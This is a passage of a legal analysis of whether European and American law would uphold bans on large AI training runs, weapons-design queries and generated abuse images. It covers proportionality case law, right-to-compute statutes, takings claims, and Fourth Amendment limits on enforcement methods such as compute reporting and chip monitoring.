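German courts take the last three steps separately. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg usually combines them by asking whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society". In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), it explained that this requires a "pressing social need", a proportionate measure, and "relevant and sufficient" reasons. It also allows national authorities a margin of appreciation, or some room to judge for themselves what their country needs.

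### Orders that stop publication

*Observer and Guardian* is also a leading Strasbourg case on prior restraint. In 1986 the two newspapers reported allegations by Peter Wright, a former officer of the British Security Service whose memoir, *Spycatcher*, was still unpublished. An English judge temporarily barred them from publishing more information from Wright. In July 1987 the book came out in the United States, and people in Britain could order copies from abroad, but the House of Lords kept the restrictions in force, and they lasted until October 1988.

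The European Court of Human Rights approved the order for the first year. Nobody yet knew exactly what the book would contain, and if the papers had printed its secrets before the trial, the government would have had nothing left to protect by winning. The order also left the papers free to campaign for an inquiry into the service and repeat certain material that was already public. Once the book was published in America, its secrets were public too. The government was by then mainly defending the service's reputation and discouraging other officers from writing memoirs, and the judges held that these reasons did not justify keeping the order in place.

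The Convention has no equivalent of the American presumption against prior restraints, and Article 10 even lets states license broadcasters and cinemas. The Strasbourg court gives prior restraints only "the most careful scrutiny", especially for news, which soon loses its value. Still, the British order, much like the American injunction in the hydrogen bomb case, lost its justification once the information had come out elsewhere. A European government that tried to stop a newspaper from describing a dangerous model would have the same problem once a foreign paper published the details. A ban on running the model could remain justified for longer, because each new use may do harm even when the weights are no longer secret.

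The legal basis for a restraint matters too, as *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012, reprinted on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu) shows. Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work on a website hosted by Google Sites. In 2009 a Turkish criminal court ordered a block on another person's Google site, which prosecutors said insulted the memory of Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. At the telecommunications authority's request, the court then extended the block to all of Google Sites. Yıldırım lost access to his own site, although nobody had accused him of anything.

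Turkish law let judges block particular publications they suspected of being illegal, but not an entire domain, so the Strasbourg judges found a violation at the second step. They added that any system of prior restraint needs "tight control over the scope of bans" and effective review by courts. The Turkish courts had accepted the authority's view without checking whether a narrower block was possible or how many other people would lose access.

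A government would repeat Turkey's mistake if it shut down a whole cloud service because one customer was training an illegal model there. The case may also help challengers at the first step, because the judges held that Article 10 protects the means of spreading information as well as the information itself, and many people now write with AI models. But someone who questions a model at home and deletes the answers isn't spreading information. They would have to rely on their right to receive information, or on Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life.

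### A ban on research

In the closest Strasbourg case on forbidden research, Adelina Parrillo had embryos in storage from fertility treatment and, after her partner died, wanted to give them to scientists. A 2004 Italian law prohibited this. It punished experiments on human embryos with two to six years in prison, according to Law & Religion UK's *Art. 8, embryo donation and scientific research* (2015), and required her to keep the embryos frozen until they died. She complained that Italy had violated her rights to private life and property.

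In *Case of Parrillo v. Italy* (August 2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by sixteen votes to one that Italy's ban on donating embryos to science did not violate Parrillo's right to respect for her private life. It refused to consider her property claim on its merits, because a human embryo is not a possession. The court accepted that the embryos, which carried her DNA, were part of her identity. But Progress Educational Trust's *Human rights court upholds Italy's prohibition on donating embryos to science* explains that the judges gave Italy a wide margin of appreciation, because embryo research is morally sensitive and European countries disagree about it. They also thought that donating embryos was less central to her life than a decision about becoming a parent.

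A government defending the training ban would cite *Parrillo*. Italy had banned a whole line of embryo research under threat of prison, and it did not have to prove that the research would hurt anyone. But the precedent may not apply to a training ban, for two reasons. Parrillo was a donor, not a scientist, so the judges did not have to weigh a researcher's freedom against the ban. Italy was also protecting the embryo itself, on moral grounds that evidence could not have settled. The danger of a large training run is at least partly a question of fact, so judges could reasonably ask the government for evidence.

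Parrillo also accused Italy of inconsistency because it let its scientists work with cell lines taken from embryos destroyed abroad. The judges replied that this did not directly affect her own right. An AI company could make a similar complaint about a country that banned large training runs but let its citizens use models from countries without a ban. The company would have a better chance at the EU's Court of Justice, which often asks whether a law pursues its aim consistently.

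### Hacking tools in Germany

Germany has already tried to ban a type of program. Since August 2007, section 202c of its Criminal Code has punished people who prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit such a crime. But people who test networks for weaknesses use many of the same programs as criminals, such as those that list the open connections on a network.

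In *Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Stuckenberg warned that a program's suitability for crime must not be enough for the law to cover it, because people can commit computer crimes with ordinary software. He contrasted the German draft with the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which covers only programs "designed or adapted primarily" for such offences.

Several people who worked with such tools, including a university teacher, asked Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to strike the offence down. On May 18, 2009, in *2 BvR 2233/07*, the court declined to take up their complaints because the offence, properly read, did not threaten their work. A program falls under section 202c only if somebody developed or modified it to commit these crimes, and that intention must be outwardly visible, for example in how the program works or how the seller advertises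 it. Dual-use tools are therefore legal. A security tester may even obtain real malware to try out on a client's system with permission, because he isn't preparing a crime.

The law stayed in force, and the people who had complained could carry on working. European courts often deal with a law that is too broad in this way, whereas an American court might have struck this one down for overbreadth.

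Under the same approach, a general-purpose model would stay legal even if someone could get it to explain a nerve agent, but a model trained on recipes for nerve agents and advertised to would-be poisoners would not. Britain makes a similar distinction by criminalising possession of an image model adapted for abuse images. But the German reading would not support the training ban, because a company that trains a very large model normally has no criminal purpose. The government fears the model because of what it is suitable for, and the German judges said that suitability was not enough.

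### Putting numbers on the balance

The final step of the test is the least precise. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher, tried to show that it has a rational structure. His "Weight Formula" (Alexy, in *On Balancing and Subsumption*) compares two principles, such as the freedom to train models and the protection of life. Each side of the comparison is a product of three numbers:

- How heavily the decision affects the principle. For the right, this is the burden the ban imposes. For public safety, it is the harm that would follow without the ban. A light effect counts as 1, a moderate effect as 2 and a serious effect as 4.
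- The abstract weight of the principle, on the same scale. This is how much it matters in general, before anyone looks at the facts of the case.
- How certain the factual claims are. A certain claim counts as 1, a plausible claim as 1/2, and a claim that is merely not obviously false as 1/4.

The judge divides the product for the right by the product for public safety. The ban is unconstitutional if the result is above 1 and stands if it is below 1. If the result is exactly 1, Alexy leaves the decision to the legislature.

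Suppose the abstract weights are equal, so they cancel out. The training ban affects only a few very large companies, which may still train smaller models, so a judge might call the burden light (1). The burden is also certain (1). The harm the ban is meant to prevent would be serious (4), but suppose the evidence for it is weak (1/4). The result is (1 × 1)/(4 × 1/4) = 1, which is a tie, and the ban survives because the legislature may choose in a tie.

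Now suppose that the government lowers the threshold so far that it has to inspect home computers to enforce the ban. Germany's constitution protects the confidentiality and integrity of people's computer systems, a right its Constitutional Court recognised in the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Online Durchsuchung* (2008), so a judge might well call this burden serious. The result is then 4/(4 × 1/4) = 4, and the ban fails. The other combinations, again for a serious harm and equal abstract weights, come out as follows:

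| Burden on the right | Weak evidence of harm (1/4) | Plausible evidence (1/2) | Certain harm (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1) | 1, a tie | 1/2, the ban stands | 1/4, the ban stands |
| Moderate (2) | 2, the ban fails | 1, a tie | 1/2, the ban stands |
| Serious (4) | 4, the ban fails | 2, the ban fails | 1, a tie |

The assumption of equal abstract weights favors the companies. Most people would give life more weight than the freedom to do business, and doubling the weight of life turns the first tie into a clear win for the government. The version that reaches into homes would still fail, with a score of 2.

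The formula resembles the American test in *Dennis*, since both discount a harm by how uncertain it is. In *Dennis*, however, a terrible enough harm could justify almost anything. Alexy's basic scale stops at 4, so a government can't win just by describing a bigger disaster. But this also means the formula gives the same number to a dangerous factory and to the end of civilisation. Alexy accepts finer scales with higher top values, but these would make it easier again to justify a ban by describing a bigger disaster.

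### Can anyone measure such things?

Critics say that the numbers are an illusion, because a company's freedom and a stranger's safety have no common unit. The title of an article by the legal scholar Niels Petersen likens the problem to comparing the length of lines to the weight of stones. A related objection is that Alexy's labels "light", "moderate" and "serious" only put burdens in order. Nothing shows that a serious burden is exactly four times a light one, and without that the multiplication means little. A law's validity shouldn't depend on whether "serious" counts as 3 or 4, but with 3 the tie on the training ban would become 1/(3 × 1/4), or 4/3, and the ban would fail.

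*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes a broader version of the complaint. Some critics argue that a right loses the force it should have if a judge may weigh it against anything the government wants, and they deny that weighing is a rational method at all. Others worry instead that balancing constrains legislatures too much.

Alexy replies that judges compare freedom and safety indirectly, using the constitution as a common standard to assess how serious a burden is and how important it is to prevent a harm. The numbers only illustrate the structure of the argument. A judge who calls a burden "light" must give reasons for that description, just as a judge applying an ordinary rule must defend his account of the facts. *On Apples and Oranges*, a reply to Petersen, distinguishes the moderate view that balancing is sometimes rational from the radical views that it always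 is or never is.

The reply works for clear cases. Almost everyone would agree, without a unit of measurement, that making a company file a report is a lighter burden than searching a family's laptop. The reply works less well in close cases, because reasonable judges could describe the same burden as light or moderate, and the result depends on which description they choose. For the training ban, the formula is most useful for identifying which disagreement matters. Better evidence of danger makes the ban easy to defend if the burden is light, but if enforcement reaches into homes, the two sides only tie even when harm is certain, unless safety has more abstract weight.

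### What EU law already forbids

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mostly regulates products and services. Article 5 bans some practices, including manipulating people in ways likely to cause them significant harm and scoring citizens on their social behaviour. *Chapter II* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the full list. The bans generally apply when someone sells a system, puts it into service or uses it, but they don't make it illegal to own one.

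Article 2 of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts a good deal of private computing. The act doesn't apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, or to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also imposes no duties on individuals who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Lawyers still disagree about how far the exemptions protect a company that uses a powerful model internally without releasing it.

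The act's threshold of 10^25 operations is not a ban either. A developer whose model exceeds it has safety duties and must also notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, even if the model is open-source. But the developer may try to prove that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and must update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, according to *Article 51* (European Commission, 2026). This rule is much easier to defend as proportionate than the training ban would be, because a company that exceeds the threshold can contest the classification and continue training.

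The strongest power over general-purpose models is in Article 93, which lets the Commission request, where "necessary and appropriate", that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission's *Article 93* (2026)). A provider that ignores the request risks a fine. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action. Having this milder option to try first would help the Commission at the necessity step. But Article 93 does not expressly let the Commission stop a training run, and a recall would do little about weights that people had already downloaded.

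In July 2026 the EU amended the act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the most important change for most businesses was the delay of the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The amendment also added two prohibitions, which have applied since December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material, including fully synthetic images.

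The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not ban every system capable of producing such images. A provider breaks the law by releasing a system intended to produce them, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or cleaned training data, when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images. A user breaks the law only by using a system with the aim of making the forbidden material, not by producing it accidentally. The regulation goes further than the German reading of section 202c, because a provider with no criminal purpose can be liable for poor safeguards.

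The lawmakers applied the proportionality test in the preamble. They wrote that the prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but protect other people's rights, are "closely tailored" and leave the essence of both freedoms intact. A court need not agree with their assessment, which also doesn't mention Article 13, on which an artist or a researcher might rely. Still, the case for the prohibitions looks strong, at least for pictures of real people, because the harm is well documented and a company can comply by installing safeguards.

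The new prohibition apparently doesn't cover a man who generates sexual images of invented children at home for himself, because the AI Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. He may still be committing a crime under national law. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires member states to criminalise producing and possessing realistic images of this kind. But it lets them exempt someone who produces and keeps such images solely for private use, if there is no risk that the images will spread and he used no pornographic material of real children to make them. An image from a model trained on photographs of abuse might not meet that last condition.

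## What protection does owning the hardware add?

An American who owns her computer can object that a ban interferes with her property, whether or not running a program is speech. She might rely on a state statute that directly protects private computing, or on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use.

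### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana enacted the first general right-to-compute statute in April 2025. In the *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the Montana Legislature found that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression "also embody the notion of" a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Government restrictions on private ownership of computational resources, or on their use for lawful purposes, must pass strict scrutiny, meaning they must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The definition of computational resources is broad enough that it arguably covers a filing cabinet, since it includes any tool, digital or analog, that helps people process or store information.

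A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the state cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act gives four examples:

- making operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure adopt a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content;
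- preventing or ending nuisances caused by data centres.

The third example on the list covers distributing images, not generating them. The list is not exhaustive, but a state would need some other compelling interest to enforce the image ban against a man who shared nothing.

The act also imposes one duty. If an AI system makes or heavily influences consequential decisions at a facility such as a power plant, its deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy, though only after deployment. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that the original bill also required a way to disable the system's control and return control to people, but legislators removed this requirement. *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (Lee and Castro, 2025) still lists human control among the requirements, but it is not in the enacted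 text.

Another clause provides that the act does not preempt federal law. It couldn't anyway, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. If Congress passed the training ban, a company in Montana would have to obey it.

The statute's main sentence is ambiguous. It applies to restrictions on lawful computing, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If those words only describe such restrictions, all of them must pass the test. If the words set a condition, the owner must first prove an infringement, which reopens the argument over whether running a program is expression. The legislature's findings favour the broader reading because they apply the same test to "any restrictions" without mentioning infringement.

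### What is a lawful purpose?

The phrase "for lawful purposes" could leave the right with almost no effect. Lee and Castro read the act as protecting only what existing state and federal law permits. If a new ban counts as existing law once it takes effect, the legislature can avoid the test by making a computation a crime, because nobody can then perform it for a lawful purpose.

A court would have good reason to reject that reading. The act's definition of government actions includes any "law" enacted by any branch of state government, and that word would have little effect if each new criminal law removed the conduct it banned from the act's protection. A judge could instead ask whether the owner's purpose would be lawful without the challenged rule. A company that wants to train a very large model to design medicines has a lawful purpose, even if a rule limits the size of the training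 run. Someone using a model to plan a mass poisoning has an unlawful purpose under laws that have nothing to do with computers, so the act would not protect them from the weapons-design ban, though it might protect a vaccine researcher who had asked similar questions.

Even on the better reading, an ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810) that, as a general rule, one legislature may repeal any act that an earlier one had the power to pass. If Montana adopted the training ban in 2027, its courts would try to reconcile the two statutes. If they couldn't, the ban would normally prevail because it is later and more specific. The findings about the state constitution look like an attempt to avoid this, since a constitutional right would bind the legislature. But judges decide what a constitution means, and lawmakers can't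 amend it through a statutory finding.

The act is much stronger against counties, cities and state agencies, whose rules rank below state statutes. Missoula County could provide a test. Fairbanks reports in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* that its commissioners voted unanimously in July 2026 to stop new or expanded data centres for up to a year while they revise the zoning rules. Their concerns included noise, heat, and water and electricity use. If a developer sues, the commissioners could cite the act's fourth example in their defence, but they would still have to show that milder rules would not be enough. The legislature could also settle the matter when it meets in early 2027. In *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, Drew (2026) quotes one commissioner as saying that the legislature has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula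 County has done".

### Other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state lawmakers to introduce, adopted a close copy of Montana's act as a model in August 2025. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* leaves out the duty on critical infrastructure.

New Hampshire has considered a right to compute most fully. Representative Keith Ammon first proposed a constitutional amendment, which would have bound later legislatures. New Hampshire General Court's *relating to the right to compute* (2025) records a 17–0 committee vote against it, and the House rejected it in January 2026. Two months later the House passed Ammon's bill for an ordinary statute, so it was willing to create the right only in a form that legislators could later repeal. In May the Senate sent the bill for further study, the latest step shown in New Hampshire General Court's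 *relative to the right to compute* (2026). According to Cornerstone's *relative to the right to compute* (2026), 96 people had submitted testimony against the bill and 11 in favour.

Elsewhere, most of the bills have stalled. An Idaho bill that would have declared computation a form of protected expression never left committee. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists Virginia's bill as dead for the 2026 session, and Ohio's was still in a House committee, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*. Legislators also introduced a bill in South Carolina, according to Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained*. Arizona did enact a narrower law in April 2025, which stops local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home.

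In *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (James Madison Institute, 2025), Taylor Barkley calls the computer an amplifier of human cognition, like the abacus and the slide rule. He wants the law to punish harmful conduct and leave powerful tools alone, and he sees a right to compute as a defence against rules based on compute thresholds. Ammon goes further. In an email quoted in Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to Compute’ Bill Passes House While Proposed Data Center Precautions Flop*, he compares logic gates, the basic switches in a processor, to the alphabet. He argues that the government should need a compelling reason to restrict how people combine gates, just as it does to restrict how they combine letters.

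The comparison is neat, but the state may punish threats and fraud without passing strict scrutiny each time, and gates do much besides communicate.

Critics think large companies will benefit most from right-to-compute laws. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports concerns that the laws will stop states and towns from regulating AI projects. Leslie Zellers, a lawyer with the Local Solutions Support Center, which tracks state laws that override local ones, argues in Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate Data Centers* that these laws are nearly impossible to undo once passed. That overstates the legal difficulty, since a simple majority of legislators can repeal them, but a county that wants to regulate a data centre cannot. Arizona's law shows that a state can protect people who compute at home without giving data centres the same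 protection.

### Mining cryptocurrency in New York and Montana

Before the arguments over AI, New York had already restricted proof-of-work mining, the method behind Bitcoin, because of the electricity it uses. In this kind of mining, computers compete to find a number that produces a sufficiently small result when put through a fixed formula, and they can find it only by guessing repeatedly. The winner adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public ledger and receives new coins, while the other computers' guesses are useless.

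Some cryptocurrency miners bought or built power plants to run their machines. In November 2022, New York stopped issuing new air permits for two years to fossil-fuel plants that powered miners on site (New York State Senate, *Moratorium on air permit issuance and renewal*). An existing plant could renew its permit if it did not increase the power it used for mining. The law did not ban mining itself. A person could still run the same program on a home computer, and a company could run it on power from the public grid.

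A miner could complain that the state singled out his program, since a gas plant supplying a bank's computers could still get a permit. But New York's reason was pollution, and the plant emits the same gases whatever the guesses mean, which nobody reads in any case. A First Amendment challenge would therefore probably fail at the first step, as the bookshop's did in *Arcara*. If a court did find something expressive in mining, it would apply no more than intermediate scrutiny.

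The state designed the pause better than it carried it out. The law required a study of mining's environmental effects, but Earthjustice's *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) reported that officials had not finished it a month before the two-year pause ended. New York began a broader pause in July 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a one-year suspension of discretionary environmental permits for new data centres expected to draw more than 50 megawatts, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026). The order applies according to a data centre's expected power draw, regardless of which programs it runs.

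Montana took the opposite approach to mining. Under a 2023 law, set out in the Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025), local governments may not impose requirements on mining businesses that they don't also impose on data centres. They also may not keep miners out of industrial zones, or stop people from mining at home except under existing noise ordinances. A county that copied New York's rule and applied it only to miners would probably break this law. A county can still regulate miners and other data centres equally. Missoula County's rules, which it adopted in 2021 after complaints about the noise and energy use of a mine in an old mill, cover both.

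### When must the government pay for a ban?

A government can ban a use of property without compensating the owner, even when the ban costs the owner a lot of money. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877, when brewing was legal. Kansas then prohibited alcohol, which reduced the brewery's value from $10,000 to at most $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state did not have to compensate him, because it had forbidden a use it considered harmful and had not taken the building for public use. Mugler still owned the brewery and could use it for anything lawful.

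Mugler's lawyers also argued that no legislature could stop a man from making beer for himself. The Court rejected this too, because Kansas could reasonably conclude that home brewing would defeat the wider prohibition. A government could make the same argument about people who run forbidden programs at home. (The justices were considering liberty and property, though, not free speech.)

Courts later accepted that a rule about how people use property can amount to a taking if it goes too far. In most such cases they apply the three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978): how much the owner loses, how much the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind her investment, and what kind of action the government took. Owners usually lose under this test. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the government had banned all sales of Native American artefacts containing eagle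 feathers, including those that dealers had acquired lawfully. The Supreme Court found no taking because the dealers could still keep the artefacts, give them away, leave them to their heirs or perhaps charge people to see them.

The rule is stricter for land that loses all its value. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and two years later the state barred him from building houses on them. A trial court found that this made the lots worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that when a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, the government must pay, unless existing property or nuisance law already forbade what the owner wanted to do. Justice Antonin Scalia added that owners of personal property (movable things) ought to know that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if they can profit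 from it only by selling it or making it for sale. The remark was not necessary to the decision, but it weakens the case for compensating someone with a warehouse full of chips.

Personal property gets full protection when the government actually takes it. Under a farm programme to stabilise prices, federal officials required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year, and the Horne family refused. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court held that this was a taking, just as seizing land would have been. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledged that a limit on production might have cost growers just as much without being a taking, but this requirement was a taking because the government acquired the raisins.

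### Forbidding one use of a chip

A chip is personal property, and most chips have many uses, so an owner would rarely get compensation for a ban on one use. The government could easily defend the training ban because it forbids no chip and no kind of program. The owner of a huge cluster could still train several models, each with fewer than 10^26 operations, or rent out the chips to people who want to run existing models. She might earn less, but Mugler got no compensation even though his brewery lost three-quarters of its value. The weapons-design ban and the image ban would barely reduce the value of ordinary hardware.

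A ban that left certain chips with no lawful use would be harder to defend. Specialised mining chips, for example, can do little except mine a particular kind of cryptocurrency. Under *Andrus* and Scalia's remark in *Lucas*, even their owner would probably lose if he could still sell them in another state or abroad. He would have a better claim if the ban were national, exports were illegal too, and he had bought the chips before anyone could have expected the law. A company buying a training cluster in late 2026 could hardly claim it had no warning, since a bill to ban the most advanced systems was already before Congress.

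If officials seized the chips and used them in a government laboratory, *Horne* would require payment. It is less clear whether the government would have to pay if the law merely ordered owners to get rid of them. In 2020 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, considered Maryland's ban on possessing devices that make rifles fire faster. It found no taking, because the state had not acquired the devices for itself or anyone else. One of the three judges dissented.

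A data centre also includes land and a building, so *Lucas* is relevant again, but a site that cannot be used for training runs can usually be used for something else. Temporary pauses are easier still to defend. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

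WilmerHale expects developers to bring takings and First Amendment claims against data centre moratoria, but the early lawsuits it describes rely mostly on state law. In one North Carolina lawsuit, a company alleges that it spent more than $11 million in reliance on a county permit before the county imposed a moratorium. Such spending is good evidence of a reasonable expectation, so a company that built a cluster with a government licence for large training runs would have a stronger claim than one that assumed such runs would stay legal.

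Even an owner who wins under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause usually gets money, not permission to run the program. The clause allows the government to take property for public use if it pays for it, so a state willing to pay the owners can keep its ban.

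## Can a ban be enforced without searching or locking private computers?

A government that bans a computation still has to find out who is performing it. Suppose the courts uphold the image ban. If a man generates a forbidden picture on his laptop and shows it to nobody, the police can discover it only by searching his computer, and the state can prevent it only by making the computer block such pictures. Either approach may also affect people who have never made one, so enforcing even a lawful ban may restrain thought.

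Governments have four main ways to enforce a ban of this sort:

| Method | When it acts | What it reveals about users |
|---|---|---|
| Police investigate after somebody suffers harm | Afterwards | Nothing, unless they become suspects |
| Data centres and chip sellers report large customers | Before or during a large run | Who the large customers are and how much computing power they buy |
| Chips record how people use them | During the run | The amount of computing and, in some designs, the kind of program |
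| Devices check each job and refuse forbidden ones | Before the job runs | Potentially everything, if the device reports what it checks |

The wording of a ban also affects what must be inspected to enforce it. To enforce the training ban, officials only need to count operations. A device that enforced the image ban would have to scan pictures, and one that enforced the weapons-design ban would have to analyze people's questions and infer why they were asking.

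### Investigating after the harm

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search a home or a computer in it, and a judge may grant one only if they show probable cause. The amendment also limits what police may learn about a home from outside. In 1992 federal agents suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana under powerful lamps in his Oregon house. They pointed a thermal imager at the house from a car and saw that part of it was unusually hot. They used this, along with his electricity bills and informants' tips, to get a warrant. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that using the imager was itself a search. Police presumptively need a warrant to use a device that the public does not generally have to learn details of a home, if they could otherwise have learned those details only by going inside.

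A computer that trains a model for weeks gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity. Under *Kyllo*, officials would generally need a warrant to scan houses for that heat. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit applied similar reasoning to electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded each home's use every fifteen minutes. The court held that collecting the readings was a search, but a reasonable one, because the city collected them to run its power grid and not to look for criminals.

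Investigating only after harm occurs leaves nearly everyone's computer alone. It is a poor way to prevent a mass poisoning, because an arrest comes too late for the victims. It also seldom catches people whose computations harmed nobody, but the state has the least reason to forbid those computations.

### Reports from data centres and chip sellers

A company that wants to perform 10^26 operations has to buy or rent thousands of chips, so the state can ask the suppliers. A law could require data centres to report any customer who approaches the threshold, much as American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. The Supreme Court upheld this reporting requirement for banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Each data centre report would contain a name and a quantity, and nobody would be reported for buying one graphics card.

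Inspectors might also want to see the supplier's records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep records about their guests and show those records to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule but not the duty to keep records. It held that owners must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before the state can punish them for refusing it.

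The rule is looser for "closely regulated" industries. The Court had recognised only four: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the public. A government that feared superhuman AI would argue that a very large data centre does pose such a risk.

*Patel* protects the business, not its customers. Under the older third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. The Supreme Court limited that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), after the FBI obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The records showed almost everywhere he had been, and the Court held that the government generally needs a warrant for such records.

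In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended this protection to location histories that Google stores for its users, even when police ask for only a couple of hours of data. The Court compared the histories to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even though they are stored on Google's servers. Macdonald (2026) reports in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* that the vote was six to three and that police can still obtain such records.

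By that reasoning, a person's questions to a model on a rented server deserve at least as much protection, since they can reveal what she is thinking and not just where she is. The number of chips she rents looks more like a bank record. Courts would therefore probably uphold a reporting law limited to quantities but strike down one that made cloud companies hand over customers' questions without a warrant.

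### Chips that keep records

The most detailed plan for monitoring chips is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these limits:

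- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.
- Nobody may keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The treaty's limit is a hundredth of the training ban's. The treaty would have prohibited the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

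The coalition would first have to locate the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, mandatory reports, power consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then check whether chips in monitored facilities were running existing models or training new ones, which would at first require physical access. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips can later do much of this work, but the technology for checking chips remotely is still at an early stage. If these mechanisms could prove that a chip was only running an approved model, inspectors would need to visit less often.

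How far such a chip intrudes depends on what it records. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Supreme Court held that police may let a trained dog sniff a car during a lawful traffic stop, because the dog reveals only illegal drugs, which nobody has a right to possess. The Court contrasted the dog with the imager in *Kyllo*, which could also detect lawful activity. A chip that signaled only when a run passed the legal limit would resemble the dog, while one that listed its owner's programs would resemble the imager. The comparison to the dog would be weaker inside a home, because the Court held in 2013 that bringing such a dog to a suspect's front porch was a search.

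European judges would also consider how the mechanism affects people who aren't suspects. Russian law required messaging services to give the security service the means to decrypt users' messages. In 2017 the service demanded that Telegram do this for six users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not comply without weakening encryption for all its users. Another user, Anton Podchasov, took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which found a violation of his right to private life in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). The judges accepted that criminals also use encryption, but thought it disproportionate to weaken everyone's security to read a few people's messages, especially as criminals could exploit the same weakness.

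A law requiring a backdoor in every processor, so that officials could inspect what any owner was computing, would have the same fault. A simple operation counter in data-centre chips is much easier to defend, because it doesn't reveal what is being computed and isn't in most people's computers.

Counting operations can't show what someone asks a finished model. Scher and colleagues want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, partly because controlling its use afterwards would require more invasive measures. The ban on weapons design would need such measures.

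### Printers that refuse to make guns

American states have begun to require devices that block certain jobs, starting with 3D printers. New York's governor signed the first such law on May 27, 2026, as part of a budget bill (LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026)). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "blocking technology" as technology that keeps a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and determined that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law also covers machines that carve objects out of solid material.

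A working group of experts has a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that, probably in 2029. If the experts conclude that blocking is not yet technologically feasible, the state need not issue rules until they find that it is. Under the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), a licensed gunsmith may buy an unblocked printer only after the attorney general has verified his licences and authorised the sale in writing.

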